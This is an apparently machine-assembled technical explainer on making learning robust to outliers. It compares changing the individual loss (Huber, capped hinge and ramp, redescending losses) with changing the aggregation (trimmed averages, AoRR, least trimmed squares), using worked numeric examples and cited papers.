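# Robustness to outliers: changing the individual loss (Huber, capped hinge) or changing how losses are aggregated

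## What are individual and aggregate losses, and why do outliers upset their average?

Robustness to outliers is a learning method's ability to find the right pattern in its training data even when some examples, the outliers, do not follow that pattern. Outliers may come from typing errors, faulty sensors or deliberate attacks, or they may be accurate records of something different from the rest. They matter because most machine learning models learn by making an average of errors as small as possible, and a few huge errors can dominate an average. To guard against this, one can change how the method measures the error on each example or how it combines those errors into a single number.

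### Two levels of loss

Suppose a model has adjustable parameters θ and a training set of n examples, each of them an input x with a label or response y. A loss function turns the model's prediction on one example into a number, larger for worse predictions. Hu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning*, call this number the individual loss, and they call the loss over the whole training set the aggregate loss. If the individual losses are ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓₙ(θ), the aggregate loss is

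L(θ) = A(ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓₙ(θ)),

where A is some rule that makes one number out of n. To train the model is to find the θ that makes L smallest.

In regression, where the response is a number, squared error is a common individual loss. In classification, the most natural one is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This loss is hard to minimise, so practitioners often use a substitute such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), where z is the margin, a score that is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

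The usual choice for A is the plain average. Training by minimising the average of the individual losses is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that the goal is a low expected loss on fresh data, and that the average over a large, uncorrupted sample is a good estimate of that loss. When the sample contains outliers, the average instead estimates the expected loss on a mixture of good and bad data.

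*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) reports that the prevailing practice is to choose the individual loss first and then construct the aggregate, and that earlier surveys of loss functions assumed the aggregate was an average. But the aggregate A could also be the maximum or the median of the losses. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) treats the expected loss as one of many properties of the loss distribution, and the choice of property as a separate decision made with the loss function held fixed.

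One way to make training robust is to keep the average and change the individual loss ℓ. For regression, the Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For classification, the capped hinge loss cuts the hinge loss off at a fixed ceiling. The other way is to keep ℓ and change the aggregation A, for instance by leaving out the largest losses before averaging.

### Five numbers and their mean

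A very small data set is enough to see what goes wrong. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and suppose the task is to summarise them by one number θ. There are no inputs; the model is just θ, and its individual loss on a value x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². ERM then minimises

L(θ) = (1/5) Σ ½(xᵢ − θ)².

The derivative of L is −(1/5) Σ (xᵢ − θ), which is zero exactly when θ is the mean. The mean is 110/5 = 22, a number nowhere near any of the five. Without the 100 it would have been 2.5. The individual losses at these two values of θ show why ERM prefers 22:

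| Value | Loss at θ = 2.5 | Loss at θ = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 220.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 180.5 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 162 |
| 100 | 4,753.125 | 3,042 |
| Average | 951.125 | 761 |

Moving θ from 2.5 to 22 makes the total loss on the first four numbers about 300 times larger. The average loss still falls, because the loss on the fifth number is so large that cutting it by a third outweighs the increase on the other four.

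The derivative gives the same picture as a balance of forces, in which each example pulls θ towards itself with strength |xᵢ − θ|. At θ = 22, the four small numbers pull down with strengths 21, 20, 19 and 18, a total of 78, and the 100 alone pulls up with 78. The outlier's pull has no upper limit. Each unit added to the outlier moves the mean by a fifth of a unit, so if the 100 becomes 10,000, the mean becomes 2002.

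This requires both an individual loss whose slope grows with the error, as the squared error's does in proportion, and an aggregate that, like the average, gives every example the same weight of 1/n, however badly it fits.

One can spot and delete an outlier by eye among five numbers before training, but the standard test can miss it. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, whose mean is 6.29. If the fourth is misrecorded as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the wrong value is now only 1.79 standard deviations away. Statisticians call this masking. The 100 in the data set above also scores 1.79, and 10,000 would score about the same, because no score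 among five values can exceed 4/√5, or about 1.79. Detecting the outlier therefore first requires a fit that the outlier has not distorted.

### How much contamination it takes

The contamination fraction is the share of training examples that are outliers, here one in five. The fraction is usually smaller in real data sets, but not always negligible. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) cites a 1986 estimate that 10% is quite common.

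The breakdown point measures how much contamination a method can take. It is the smallest share of bad examples that can push the fitted model arbitrarily far off. Hubert and colleagues give the formal version, which goes back to Donoho and Huber in 1983. Start from a data set X of n observations, replace any m of them with arbitrary values to get X̃, and compare the estimates T(X) and T(X̃). The breakdown point is

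ε* = min { m/n : sup ‖T(X̃) − T(X)‖ = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all the ways of choosing and replacing the m observations.

One bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. That is 20% for five numbers and practically zero for a large data set. The median of the five numbers is 3, and it stays at 3 when the 100 becomes 10,000. Three of the five values would have to be corrupted to move the median arbitrarily far, and for large n its breakdown point is about 50%. Rousseeuw and Hubert point out that this is the best possible, because the good data need to be in the majority.

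The breakdown point has limits as a measure of robustness. A method that ignores the data and always returns 7 never breaks down. The *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* mentions this oddity. The breakdown point also doesn't measure damage that stays finite. If the fifth number were 30 instead of 100, the mean would be 8, twice the largest good value.

### Kinds of outlier

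Outliers differ in which part of the example is wrong, and also in who or what decides where the errors fall.

In the simplest case the input is ordinary and only the response or label is bad: a misread measurement, or a photograph of a cat with the label "dog". In regression such a point is a vertical outlier. A leverage point is an outlier whose input is extreme as well. (Statisticians also speak of good leverage points, which have extreme inputs but follow the pattern. Those make the fit more accurate and are not outliers.)

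Leverage points are the more dangerous outliers because they can pull the fitted line toward themselves. Rousseeuw and Hubert show this with 47 stars of the cluster CYG OB1, plotting light intensity against surface temperature. Most of the stars lie along an upward slope, but four giant stars lie far from the others and tilt the least-squares line so much that it slopes downward. The errors on the giants are then no larger than those on some of the ordinary stars, so a search for large losses around that line would miss them. The giants are correct observations of a different population.

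How accurate any method can be, even with unlimited computing power, depends on whether outliers affect only the responses or the inputs too. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with normally distributed inputs. If only the responses can be corrupted, each with the same small chance, the estimation error can still shrink to zero as the data grow, whereas an error proportional to the contamination fraction remains if the inputs can be corrupted too. The paper also gives strong evidence that no fast algorithm can exploit the advantage of having clean inputs.

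As for where the errors fall, the mildest case is pure chance. Under random classification noise each label flips with the same probability η, below one half. Diochnos gives the consequence for the 0–1 loss: a classifier whose true error rate is R disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R.

This rises with R, so the best classifier on clean data is also the best on noisy data. With η = 20%, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% have error rates of 23% and 26% on the noisy data. Their order stays the same but the gap narrows, and the sample size that guarantees a good choice grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², here about 2.8. An average of individual losses can therefore still identify the best classifier despite bad labels. It does so here because the 0–1 loss never exceeds 1 and the flips favour no classifier over another. The hinge loss has no upper limit,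 so the argument does not apply to it directly.

Corruption by an adversary does much more harm than random corruption. Diochnos restates a theorem of Kearns and Li in which an attacker gets to replace each example, both input and label, with a fixed probability. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on one input, which makes up 10% of the clean data. If the attacker can corrupt one example in eleven, they can make that input appear with the wrong label as often as with the right one. The learner then cannot determine which rule is true from any amount of data, and choosing the wrong one gives an error rate of 10%. In general, if such an attacker controls a share of at least ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε for every distribution of the data.

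In that theorem, the attacker can still change only randomly selected examples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define a stronger attacker who inspects the whole sample and then replaces any ε fraction of it with arbitrary points. They contrast this with Peter Huber's older model, in which the attacker cannot see the good data and can only add outliers to it.

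### The claim about flexibility

The idea that it is better to build in robustness at the aggregate level got its present wording during a peer review. In *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed an aggregate loss called the average of ranked range, or AoRR. It sorts the individual losses from largest to smallest, leaves out the m largest, and averages those ranked m + 1 to k. The paper, which they submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, compared AoRR with other aggregate losses: the average, the maximum, and the average of the k largest.

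In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020), one reviewer complained that the introduction left out the many existing ways of dealing with outliers, such as the Huber loss and weights on individual examples, and asked why anyone should prefer a new aggregate loss to these. Another said that the capped hinge loss was missing and that the outliers in the paper's illustrations looked like ordinary label noise.

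The authors replied that the Huber and capped hinge losses change the individual loss. Their method, AoRR, gets its robustness from the aggregate loss instead, so the user can still choose an individual loss relevant to the problem. They gave this as their reason for not comparing AoRR with the capped hinge loss. In response to a point about label noise, they said they assumed all training labels were accurate, including those of outliers. The first reviewer accepted that AoRR is widely applicable because it "doesn't require changing the individual loss", but still asked for a proper discussion of each approach's pros and cons and maintained some objections to the experiments and the amount of computation required.

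The published paper contains a shorter version of the reply. Hu and colleagues write there that changing individual losses "may not be desirable", since these losses usually relate to the learning problem and the application, and that with AoRR "the resulting learning algorithm is more flexible". They repeat this in the 2022 journal version and add the point about the user's freedom to choose. In both versions, they treat outliers as the examples with extremely large individual losses.

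The claim to be tested is that using a robust aggregate loss is more flexible than changing the individual loss. The reasoning is that an individual loss often has a meaning that comes from the application, and changing it for robustness loses some of that meaning, while a robust aggregate loss preserves it.

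## How do the Huber loss and the capped hinge loss limit the effect of an outlier?

The Huber loss limits the size of the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the model's prediction. The capped hinge loss limits the loss itself, so an example whose hinge loss exceeds the cap contributes no gradient.

### The Huber loss

Let r be the error on one example, its response minus the model's prediction. The Huber loss with threshold δ is

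ρ(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − ½δ² if |r| > δ.

Subtracting ½δ² makes the two pieces meet at |r| = δ with the same slope. The derivative is the error itself, clipped to lie between −δ and δ:

ψ(r) = max(−δ, min(r, δ)).

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, ψ measures how strongly each number pulls on the summary θ. With δ = 1.5 and θ = 3, the errors are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 97, so the pulls are −1.5, −1, 0, 1 and 1.5. They sum to zero, so the Huber fit is 3, compared with 22 for the squared error. If the 100 becomes 10,000, its pull is still 1.5 and the fit is still 3.

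Without the outlier the fit would be 2.5, so the outlier moves it by half a unit, as would any fifth number from 4.5 upwards. A second 100 would move the fit to 3.5. An outlier's pull never exceeds δ, but it never falls to zero, and the pulls of outliers on the same side add up. In a linear model the pull on the coefficients is also proportional to the input x, so the bound doesn't protect against leverage points.

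### Huber's minimax result

The Huber loss comes from Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), which describes its estimators as "intermediaries between sample mean and sample median". The Huber fit approaches the mean as δ grows and the median as δ shrinks to zero. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), Hampel calls Huber's work the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

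Huber also proved that the shape is the best possible in a certain sense. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, present the result as a game. A statistician wants to estimate the centre of some data and chooses the function ψ. An opponent then chooses the distribution of the errors, which must have the form

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is the contamination fraction, and H can be anything that keeps the errors symmetric around zero. The statistician pays

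V(ψ, F) = ∫ψ² dF / (∫ψ′ dF)²,

which is the variance of the estimate times the number of observations, when there are many observations. The sample mean corresponds to ψ(r) = r, and against it the opponent can make V as large as they like by moving H further out. Huber found that the clipped line minimises the worst-case V, with a δ that depends on ε.

Ollila and Mian (2020), in *Block-wise Minimization-Majorization algorithm for Huber's criterion*, describe the least favourable error distribution in the class as normal in the middle with double exponential tails. The negative logarithm of its density is quadratic in the middle and linear outside, which is the Huber loss up to a constant. Minimising the Huber loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation under this distribution.

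Uehara (2026), in *Bayesian X-Learner*, gives the equation that links the threshold to the contamination fraction, where φ is the standard normal density:

φ(δ)/δ − (1 − Φ(δ)) = ε / (2(1 − ε)).

The protection has a price when the data turn out to be clean. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) gives the variance of the Huber estimate on purely normal data as

G(δ) = [1 − 2δφ(δ) + 2(δ² − 1)Φ(−δ)] / (1 − 2Φ(−δ))².

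It falls from π/2, the value for the median, towards 1, the value for the mean. The efficiency of the estimate is 1/G. An efficiency of 95% means that a Huber fit to 100 clean observations is about as precise as the mean of 95. These formulas give the following values, with errors measured in standard deviations of the clean data:

| Contamination fraction ε | Best δ | Worst-case variance | Efficiency on clean data |
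|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 95.5% |
| 5.8% | 1.345 | 1.29 | 95.0% |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 92.5% |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 | 87.8% |

The usual choice in practice is δ = 1.345 standard deviations. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) explains that this number comes from the clean-data side: it is the threshold that gives 95% efficiency when there are no outliers at all. It's also the minimax choice for about 5.8% contamination. (Uehara pairs it with 5%, for which the equation gives 1.40.)

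The minimax result has two important restrictions. First, it concerns variance. Symmetric contamination makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it in any direction, whereas the 100 in the example has no counterpart at −100, and it shifts the fit. Second, the result assumes many observations per parameter. Donoho and Montanari worked out what happens in regression with normally distributed inputs when there are only m observations per parameter. If the worst-case variance in the table is v, it becomes

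1 / (1/v − 1/m),

and it is infinite once m is no larger than v. With 5% contamination and two observations per parameter, the worst-case variance is 3.38 instead of 1.26, and it becomes infinite when contamination reaches about 19%. They also ran a small simulation with 500 observations and 250 parameters. At 5% contamination the standard error stayed below 1.9 however large the outliers were. At 18.75%, just under the critical value, it rose from 2.0 to 37.9 as the size of the outliers grew from 2 to 100.

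### The scale of the errors

Setting δ at 1.345 standard deviations requires the standard deviation of the clean errors, which in practice is unknown. Using a fixed number instead is unreliable, because its effect depends on the units. Suppose the five numbers are lengths in millimetres and are converted to centimetres, giving 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10. With δ still at 1.5, the Huber fit is 0.625 cm, or 6.25 mm, which is larger than all four good values. Only the outlier's error now exceeds δ, and the outlier's pull, though capped at δ, is large compared with the spread of the other values.

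The ordinary standard deviation is a poor basis for setting δ because the outlier inflates it. For the original five numbers, the standard deviation is 43.6, which gives a δ of about 58.7 and a Huber fit of 17.2. If the 100 becomes 10,000, the standard deviation rises to 4,471 and the fit to about 1,506. The outlier's pull is still bounded, but the bound grows with the outlier, so the fit is hardly more robust than the mean.

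Huber's solution was to estimate the scale σ together with the model. In Ollila and Mian's notation, the criterion to minimise over both θ and σ is

L(θ, σ) = nασ + σ Σ ρ(rᵢ/σ),

where the threshold inside ρ is a pure number such as c = 1.345, so that the threshold in the units of the data is δ = cσ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for the model and one for the scale. For the five-number problem they are

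Σ ψ(rᵢ/σ) = 0 and (1/n) Σ ½ψ(rᵢ/σ)² = α.

The first equation is the same balance of pulls as before. The second sets σ so that the clipped errors, measured in units of σ, have the same average square as they would if the data were clean and normal. The constant α, about 0.355 for c = 1.345, makes the estimate of σ correct for such data. An outlier can add at most ½c² to the sum in the second equation, so its effect on the scale is also limited.

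For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the solution is σ = 1.97 and θ = 3.16, with a threshold δ of 2.65. Both estimates stay the same if the 100 becomes 10,000. The standard deviation of the other four numbers is 1.29, so the outlier inflates σ by only about half.

Huber's criterion is convex in θ and σ jointly. The more obvious approach, maximum likelihood, minimises n ln σ + Σ ρ(rᵢ/σ). Ollila and Mian argue against it because that function isn't convex in σ and the scale estimate it produces isn't robust. With the plain squared error and α = ½, Huber's criterion has the same minimum as the normal likelihood, which is why *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) credits Huber with having effectively "convexified" that likelihood. Later methods for regression with many candidate inputs, such as the square-root lasso and the scaled lasso, use the same idea.

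Knowing the errors' standard deviation, σ, exactly is not enough to choose the threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Free Catoni Type Joint Robust Estimation*, point out that a small threshold protects better against extreme values but increases the bias, because it also discards information in the tails. They cite a result for linear regression that the best threshold depends on the sample size, the number of inputs and the moments of the error distribution. Their analysis concerns heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are genuine and the mean is still the target. If the extreme values are mistakes, there is less reason to preserve the information in them.

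### The capped hinge loss

In classification, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) has a slope of −1 for every margin z below 1. Like the slope of the Huber loss beyond its threshold, this slope is bounded but doesn't return to zero as the error grows. Moving a badly misclassified example from a margin of −9 to −8 therefore lowers the total loss as much as moving another example from −0.5 to 0.5, although only the second change corrects a misclassification.

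The standard support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on the size of its weights. In *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014) explain that misclassified examples largely determine the boundary an SVM draws, and that the worst-classified ones affect it significantly. They attribute this sensitivity to the hinge loss being convex and having no upper limit.

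The capped hinge loss adds a ceiling c:

min(max(0, 1 − z), c).

The loss reaches the ceiling at z = 1 − c. With c = 2 this is z = −1:

| Margin z | Hinge loss | Slope | Capped hinge loss, c = 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| −9 | 10 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Capping reduces the loss for the example at z = −9 from 10 to 2, but the change in slope matters more. The example still adds 2 to the total, but small changes to the model don't alter that amount, so training proceeds as if the example were absent. If the model changes for other reasons and the example's margin rises above −1, the example affects training at full strength again. The capped hinge loss needs no separate estimate of scale because the hinge loss has a built-in unit, the margin of 1.

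The same function has gone by several names. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, call it the ramp loss and write it as the difference of two hinge losses,

R(z) = max(0, 1 − z) − max(0, s − z),

where s is the margin at which the loss becomes flat. The ceiling is then c = 1 − s, and s = −1 gives c = 2. At z = −9 the two terms are 10 and 8. A second paper from 2006 by Collobert, Sinz and colleagues writes it with a minimum, as above, and calls it a "clipped" hinge loss.

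Collobert and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of support vectors, rather than to make the SVM robust. In an SVM, every misclassified training example becomes a support vector, which the final classifier has to store and use. The number of support vectors therefore grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and training slows down. An example on the flat part of the ramp loss does not become a support vector, because the loss has no slope there. On the Adult data set, with 32,562 training examples, the ramp loss reduced the number of support vectors from 11,347 to 4,588, and the test error went from 15.1% to 15.0%. In another test, they trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from other digits and added 10% label noise. The number of support vectors fell from 3,317 to 601, and the test error was 0.5% with either loss.

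In that last experiment, capping the loss made no visible difference to accuracy, even though one label in ten was wrong. The plain hinge loss handled these errors, perhaps because they fell at random and few were extreme. Collobert and colleagues noted that earlier papers on non-convex losses had found only modest improvements in accuracy, and that a theoretical advantage once attributed to such losses "no longer looks certain".

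Wu and Liu (2007), in *Robust truncated hinge loss support vector machines*, aimed mainly for robustness. They report that their truncated hinge loss gives classifiers that are more accurate than the standard SVM and have fewer support vectors. They also proved that the loss is Fisher-consistent, meaning that minimising its expected value leads to the best possible classification rule. Their proof covers multiclass problems even where no class has a probability above one half, which they describe as particularly challenging.

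A decade later, Nie, Wang and Huang (2017), in *Multiclass Capped ℓp-Norm SVM for Robust Classifications*, combined a cap with an adjustable power p to handle "both light and heavy outliers". A small p makes the loss grow more slowly as an error increases, which limits the effect of moderate outliers below the cap, while the cap limits the effect of extreme ones. They report that the loss consistently improves classification, especially as the noise increases.

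### Bounded or convex, but not both

A loss with an upper bound cannot be convex unless it is constant. Suppose a convex function f is higher at b than at a, with a < b. To the right of b, f must lie on or above the straight line through (a, f(a)) and (b, f(b)). That line rises without limit, so f does too. If f is higher at a, the same argument applies to the left of a.

Convexity also means that the slope can never decrease as r increases. If a convex loss equals ½r² up to r = δ, its slope at δ is δ, so its slope must be at least δ for all larger r. The Huber loss keeps the slope at exactly δ. It is therefore the smallest convex loss that matches the squared error up to δ, and any loss that matches it there but gives outliers a weaker pull must be nonconvex.

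The five numbers show what one gains and loses. Cap half the squared error at 2, so that the individual loss is min(½r², 2) and a number more than 2 units from θ has no pull. The best fit is then 2.5, the mean of the four good numbers. The 100 has no effect on where the minimum lies, and neither would 10,000. The table gives the average loss at four values of θ:

| θ | Half the squared error | Huber loss, δ = 1.5 | Half the squared error, capped at 2 |
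|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 951.125 | 29.525 | **0.9** |
| 3 | 941.5 | **29.45** | 1 |
| 22 | **761** | 45.675 | 2 |
| 100 | 3,803 | 116.1 | 1.6 |

The capped loss has a second valley at θ = 100, where the outlier fits perfectly and the other four numbers are all at the ceiling. An algorithm that starts near 100 and only moves downhill will stay there. Between 6 and 98 the average loss is flat, because every number is more than 2 units away. Someone who fits the model by least squares first and then switches to the capped loss starts at the ordinary mean, 22, where the slope is zero, and makes no progress. With the Huber loss, the pulls at 22 are four times −1.5 and once 1.5, so the fit moves down towards 3. The Huber loss is convex and so has no false valleys, which means the starting point doesn't matter.

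With a capped loss, a small change in the data can also make the fit jump. If the 100 is replaced by 4.9, the capped loss is lowest at θ = 3.475, the average of the four numbers other than the 1. If it is replaced by 5.1, the capped loss is lowest at θ = 2.5, the average of the four numbers other than the 5.1. Changing one number by 0.2 therefore moves the fit by almost 1, while the Huber fit is 3 in both cases. Hard caps work best when there is a clear gap between good examples and outliers, and here there is none.

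Finding the lowest point can also take a lot of computation. *Support vector machines with the ramp loss and the hard margin loss* (2011) notes that training an SVM with the ramp loss is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Training an ordinary SVM only requires solving a standard quadratic program. The paper still reports provably optimal solutions for ramp loss problems with up to 500 observations. For larger problems, researchers more often accept a local minimum. *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine* (2014) argues that good local search is easier for the ramp loss than for other non-convex losses because the ramp loss consists of straight pieces.

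Capping the loss need not reduce precision on clean data, at least in large samples. *Adaptive Capped Least Squares* (Sun, Mao and Zhou, 2021) lets the cap on the squared error depend on the data and shows that the estimator then achieves full efficiency and the maximum breakdown point as the sample grows. Computing the estimator exactly means solving a mixed-integer program, which takes a lot of computation for large samples, although the loss also becomes "more convex-like" as the problem grows.

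### Redescending losses

Instead of cutting the pull off abruptly, one can let it fade. Statisticians call such losses redescending, because the pull first rises with the error and then descends towards zero. The best-known example is John Tukey's biweight, whose derivative is

ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/k)²)² for |r| ≤ k, and 0 beyond.

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* reports that k = 4.685 standard deviations gives 95% efficiency on clean normal data. With that k, the pull peaks at 1.34, for an error of about 2.1 standard deviations. This peak is almost the same as the maximum pull of a Huber loss with equal efficiency. The pull then declines, and errors of more than 4.685 standard deviations have no effect. With the Welsch loss, where ψ(r) = r exp(−r²/2c²), the pull of a distant outlier is negligible but never exactly zero. Uehara chose this loss for its smooth gradient.

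Both losses level off at a ceiling, so neither is convex, and they can still have local minima that are not global. An example's influence declines gradually, without the sudden change at the edge of a hard cap. A moderately suspicious example therefore keeps part of its influence, whereas the Huber loss would give it the full δ and a hard cap would give it either full influence or none.

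## How do trimmed, ranked-range and tilted objectives limit the effect of an outlier?

Trimmed and ranked-range objectives sort the individual losses and leave the largest ones out of the average. Tilted objectives keep every loss, but a negative tilt gives large losses exponentially less weight than small ones.

### Averaging by rank

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ be the individual losses sorted from largest to smallest. The order depends on the model, so an example can rank first at one θ and last at another. In this notation, the average of ranked range (AoRR) of Hu and colleagues, with 0 ≤ m < k ≤ n, is

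AoRR = (sₘ₊₁ + … + sₖ) / (k − m).

It leaves out the n − k smallest losses as well as the m largest. Several better-known aggregate losses are special cases. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, with half the squared error as the individual loss, the sorted losses at θ = 2.5 are 4,753.125, 1.125, 1.125, 0.125 and 0.125. The table gives the value of each aggregate loss there, and the θ that minimises it:

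| Aggregate loss | m | k | Value at θ = 2.5 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 5 | 951.125 | 22 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 4,753.125 | 50.5 |
| Average of the top 2 | 0 | 2 | 2,377.125 | 50.5 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 1.125 | 2 or 3 |
| Trimmed average | 1 | 5 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| AoRR | 1 | 3 | 1.125 | 2.5 |

The first three objectives have m = 0, so they include the loss on the 100. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the average of the k largest losses as a compromise between the average and the maximum, partly to protect small groups of unusual examples. Each of the k largest losses gets a weight of 1/k, so the weight on an outlier falls from 1 to 1/n as k rises from 1 to n. Hu and colleagues write that this "dilutes but not excludes" the influence of outliers.

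A top-k average dilutes the outlier only relative to the maximum loss. Every k below n still gives the outlier more weight than the plain average does. The best θ for the five numbers is 50.5, 50.5, 34.3, 26.5 and 22 for k = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so no top-k average does better here than the ordinary mean.

With m = 1, the loss on the 100 can drop out altogether. At any θ, the sum of the n − m smallest losses is the lowest total loss of any n − m examples. Minimising it over θ is therefore the same as fitting the model to every possible subset of n − m examples and keeping the subset with the lowest total loss. The five numbers have five subsets of four. The subset 1, 2, 3, 4 has a mean of 2.5 and an average loss of 0.625. The best subset that includes the 100 is 2, 3, 4, 100, with a mean of 27.25 and an average loss of 882. The trimmed average therefore gives exactly 2.5, and the gap between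 the two losses would be even larger if the 100 were 10,000.

The trimmed average also has only one local minimum in this example. At the ordinary mean, 22, the 100 has the largest loss, so trimming removes it, and minimizing the average loss on the other four numbers moves θ down to 2.5, whereas the capped squared error is flat at 22. The trimmed average isn't convex, though, because its slope drops from 48 to 23.25 as θ passes 50.5, where the largest loss switches from the 100 to the 1. AoRR with m = 1 and k = 3 has a second, very shallow local minimum at θ = 51.

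Hu and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that AoRR can completely eliminate the influence of outliers if their proportion in the training data is known. This requires m to be large enough and the outliers to have the largest losses at the final fit. If the data contain two 100s and m is still 1, one stays in and the trimmed fit is 22, the same as the ordinary mean with one 100. An m that is too large does less damage here, but it discards good data. With the original five numbers and m = 2, leaving out 4 and 100 (θ = 2) gives as good a fit as leaving out 1 and 100 (θ = 3).

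Choosing k below n leaves out the smallest losses, so that training concentrates on the examples that the model does not yet fit well. The top-k average does the same but includes the m largest losses. Hu and colleagues describe the selection in two steps. With ten losses, m = 2 and k = 6, the first step keeps the eight smallest losses and the second takes the four largest of those.

With different individual losses and values of (m, k), AoRR reproduces methods that researchers had proposed separately. Hu and colleagues point out that AoRR with the hinge loss gives the objective of the robust SVM that Kanamori and colleagues studied. Setting m = k − 1 leaves only the k-th largest loss, and minimising it is the same as minimising the maximum loss while ignoring the k − 1 worst examples. In their survey, Hu and colleagues call any such rule for combining sorted values an "aggregator" and divide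 the known ones into eight categories.

### Least trimmed squares

Statisticians have studied the average of the n − m smallest losses since the 1980s for squared errors, although Hu and colleagues write that it is "not widely studied in the literature as a learning objective". Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, observed that the full name of least squares would be "least sum of squares", and that most people had tried to make it robust by replacing the square, "not touching the summation sign". He proposed replacing the sum, which changes the aggregate loss instead of the individual loss.

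His first proposal was to minimise the median of the squared errors. For a line through points in the plane, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half of the points. In a simulation with 30 good points and a cluster of 20 bad ones, this method gave a slope of 0.97, close to the true value of 1. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method gave almost the same line as least squares.

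Minimising the median squared error has a serious drawback when the data are good, because the typical error of the fit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. For most estimators, including the mean, the rate is n^(−1/2) and four times as much data is enough. Rousseeuw therefore also described least trimmed squares (LTS), which minimises the sum of the h smallest squared errors and achieves the faster rate. In the notation above, k = n and m = n − h. Protection against outliers is greatest when h is just over half of n.

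LTS is still imprecise on clean data. Rousseeuw reports that, for normally distributed errors and large samples, its efficiency equals that of an estimator in which errors up to a cut-off c have their full pull and larger ones have none. If LTS leaves out a share α of the data, that efficiency works out as

1 − α − 2cφ(c), with c = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2),

where φ and Φ are again the density and distribution function of the standard normal. This gives the following values:

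| Share left out | Cut-off c (standard deviations) | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 72% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 56% |
| 25% | 1.15 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 7% |

The Huber loss tuned for 10% contamination has an efficiency of 92.5%. Leaving out a fixed 10% of the examples would only reduce the efficiency to about 90%. The rest of the efficiency lost to trimming, the term 2cφ(c), arises because the choice of examples depends on the fit. When θ moves slightly, the sum loses some examples on the side θ moves away from and gains others on the side it moves toward. The total loss therefore rises only slowly around its minimum, and random noise can shift the minimum a long way.

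Rousseeuw suggests a second step to recover precision. It estimates the scale of the errors from a robust fit, gives zero weight to examples whose errors are more than about three or four times that scale, and runs weighted least squares on the rest. With clean normal data, very few examples have errors that large, so the second fit uses nearly all the data. The robust aggregate loss then serves mainly to find the outliers, and weighted least squares produces the final model.

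### Replacing the sort with a threshold

Sorting makes rank-based objectives awkward to analyse, because the ranks change as θ changes. Ogryczak and Tamir (2003), in *Minimizing the sum of the k largest functions in linear time*, found a way round this while studying where to place a facility so that the sum of its k largest distances to a set of given points is as small as possible. Their formula replaces the ranks with a single threshold λ:

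s₁ + … + sₖ = min over λ of { kλ + Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊ }.

Here (a)₊ means max(0, a), and the sum on the right runs over all n examples in any order.

For any λ, the sum of the k largest losses is kλ + (s₁ − λ) + … + (sₖ − λ). Neither replacing each difference with its positive part nor adding the positive parts for the other n − k examples can decrease the total, so the expression in braces is never smaller than the sum on the left. The two are equal at λ = sₖ, because the k largest losses are all at least sₖ and the positive parts for the other examples are zero.

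Ogryczak and Tamir's proof uses the slope of the expression in λ, which is k minus the number of losses above λ. The expression falls while more than k losses are above λ and rises once fewer than k are, so its minimum is at the k-th largest loss.

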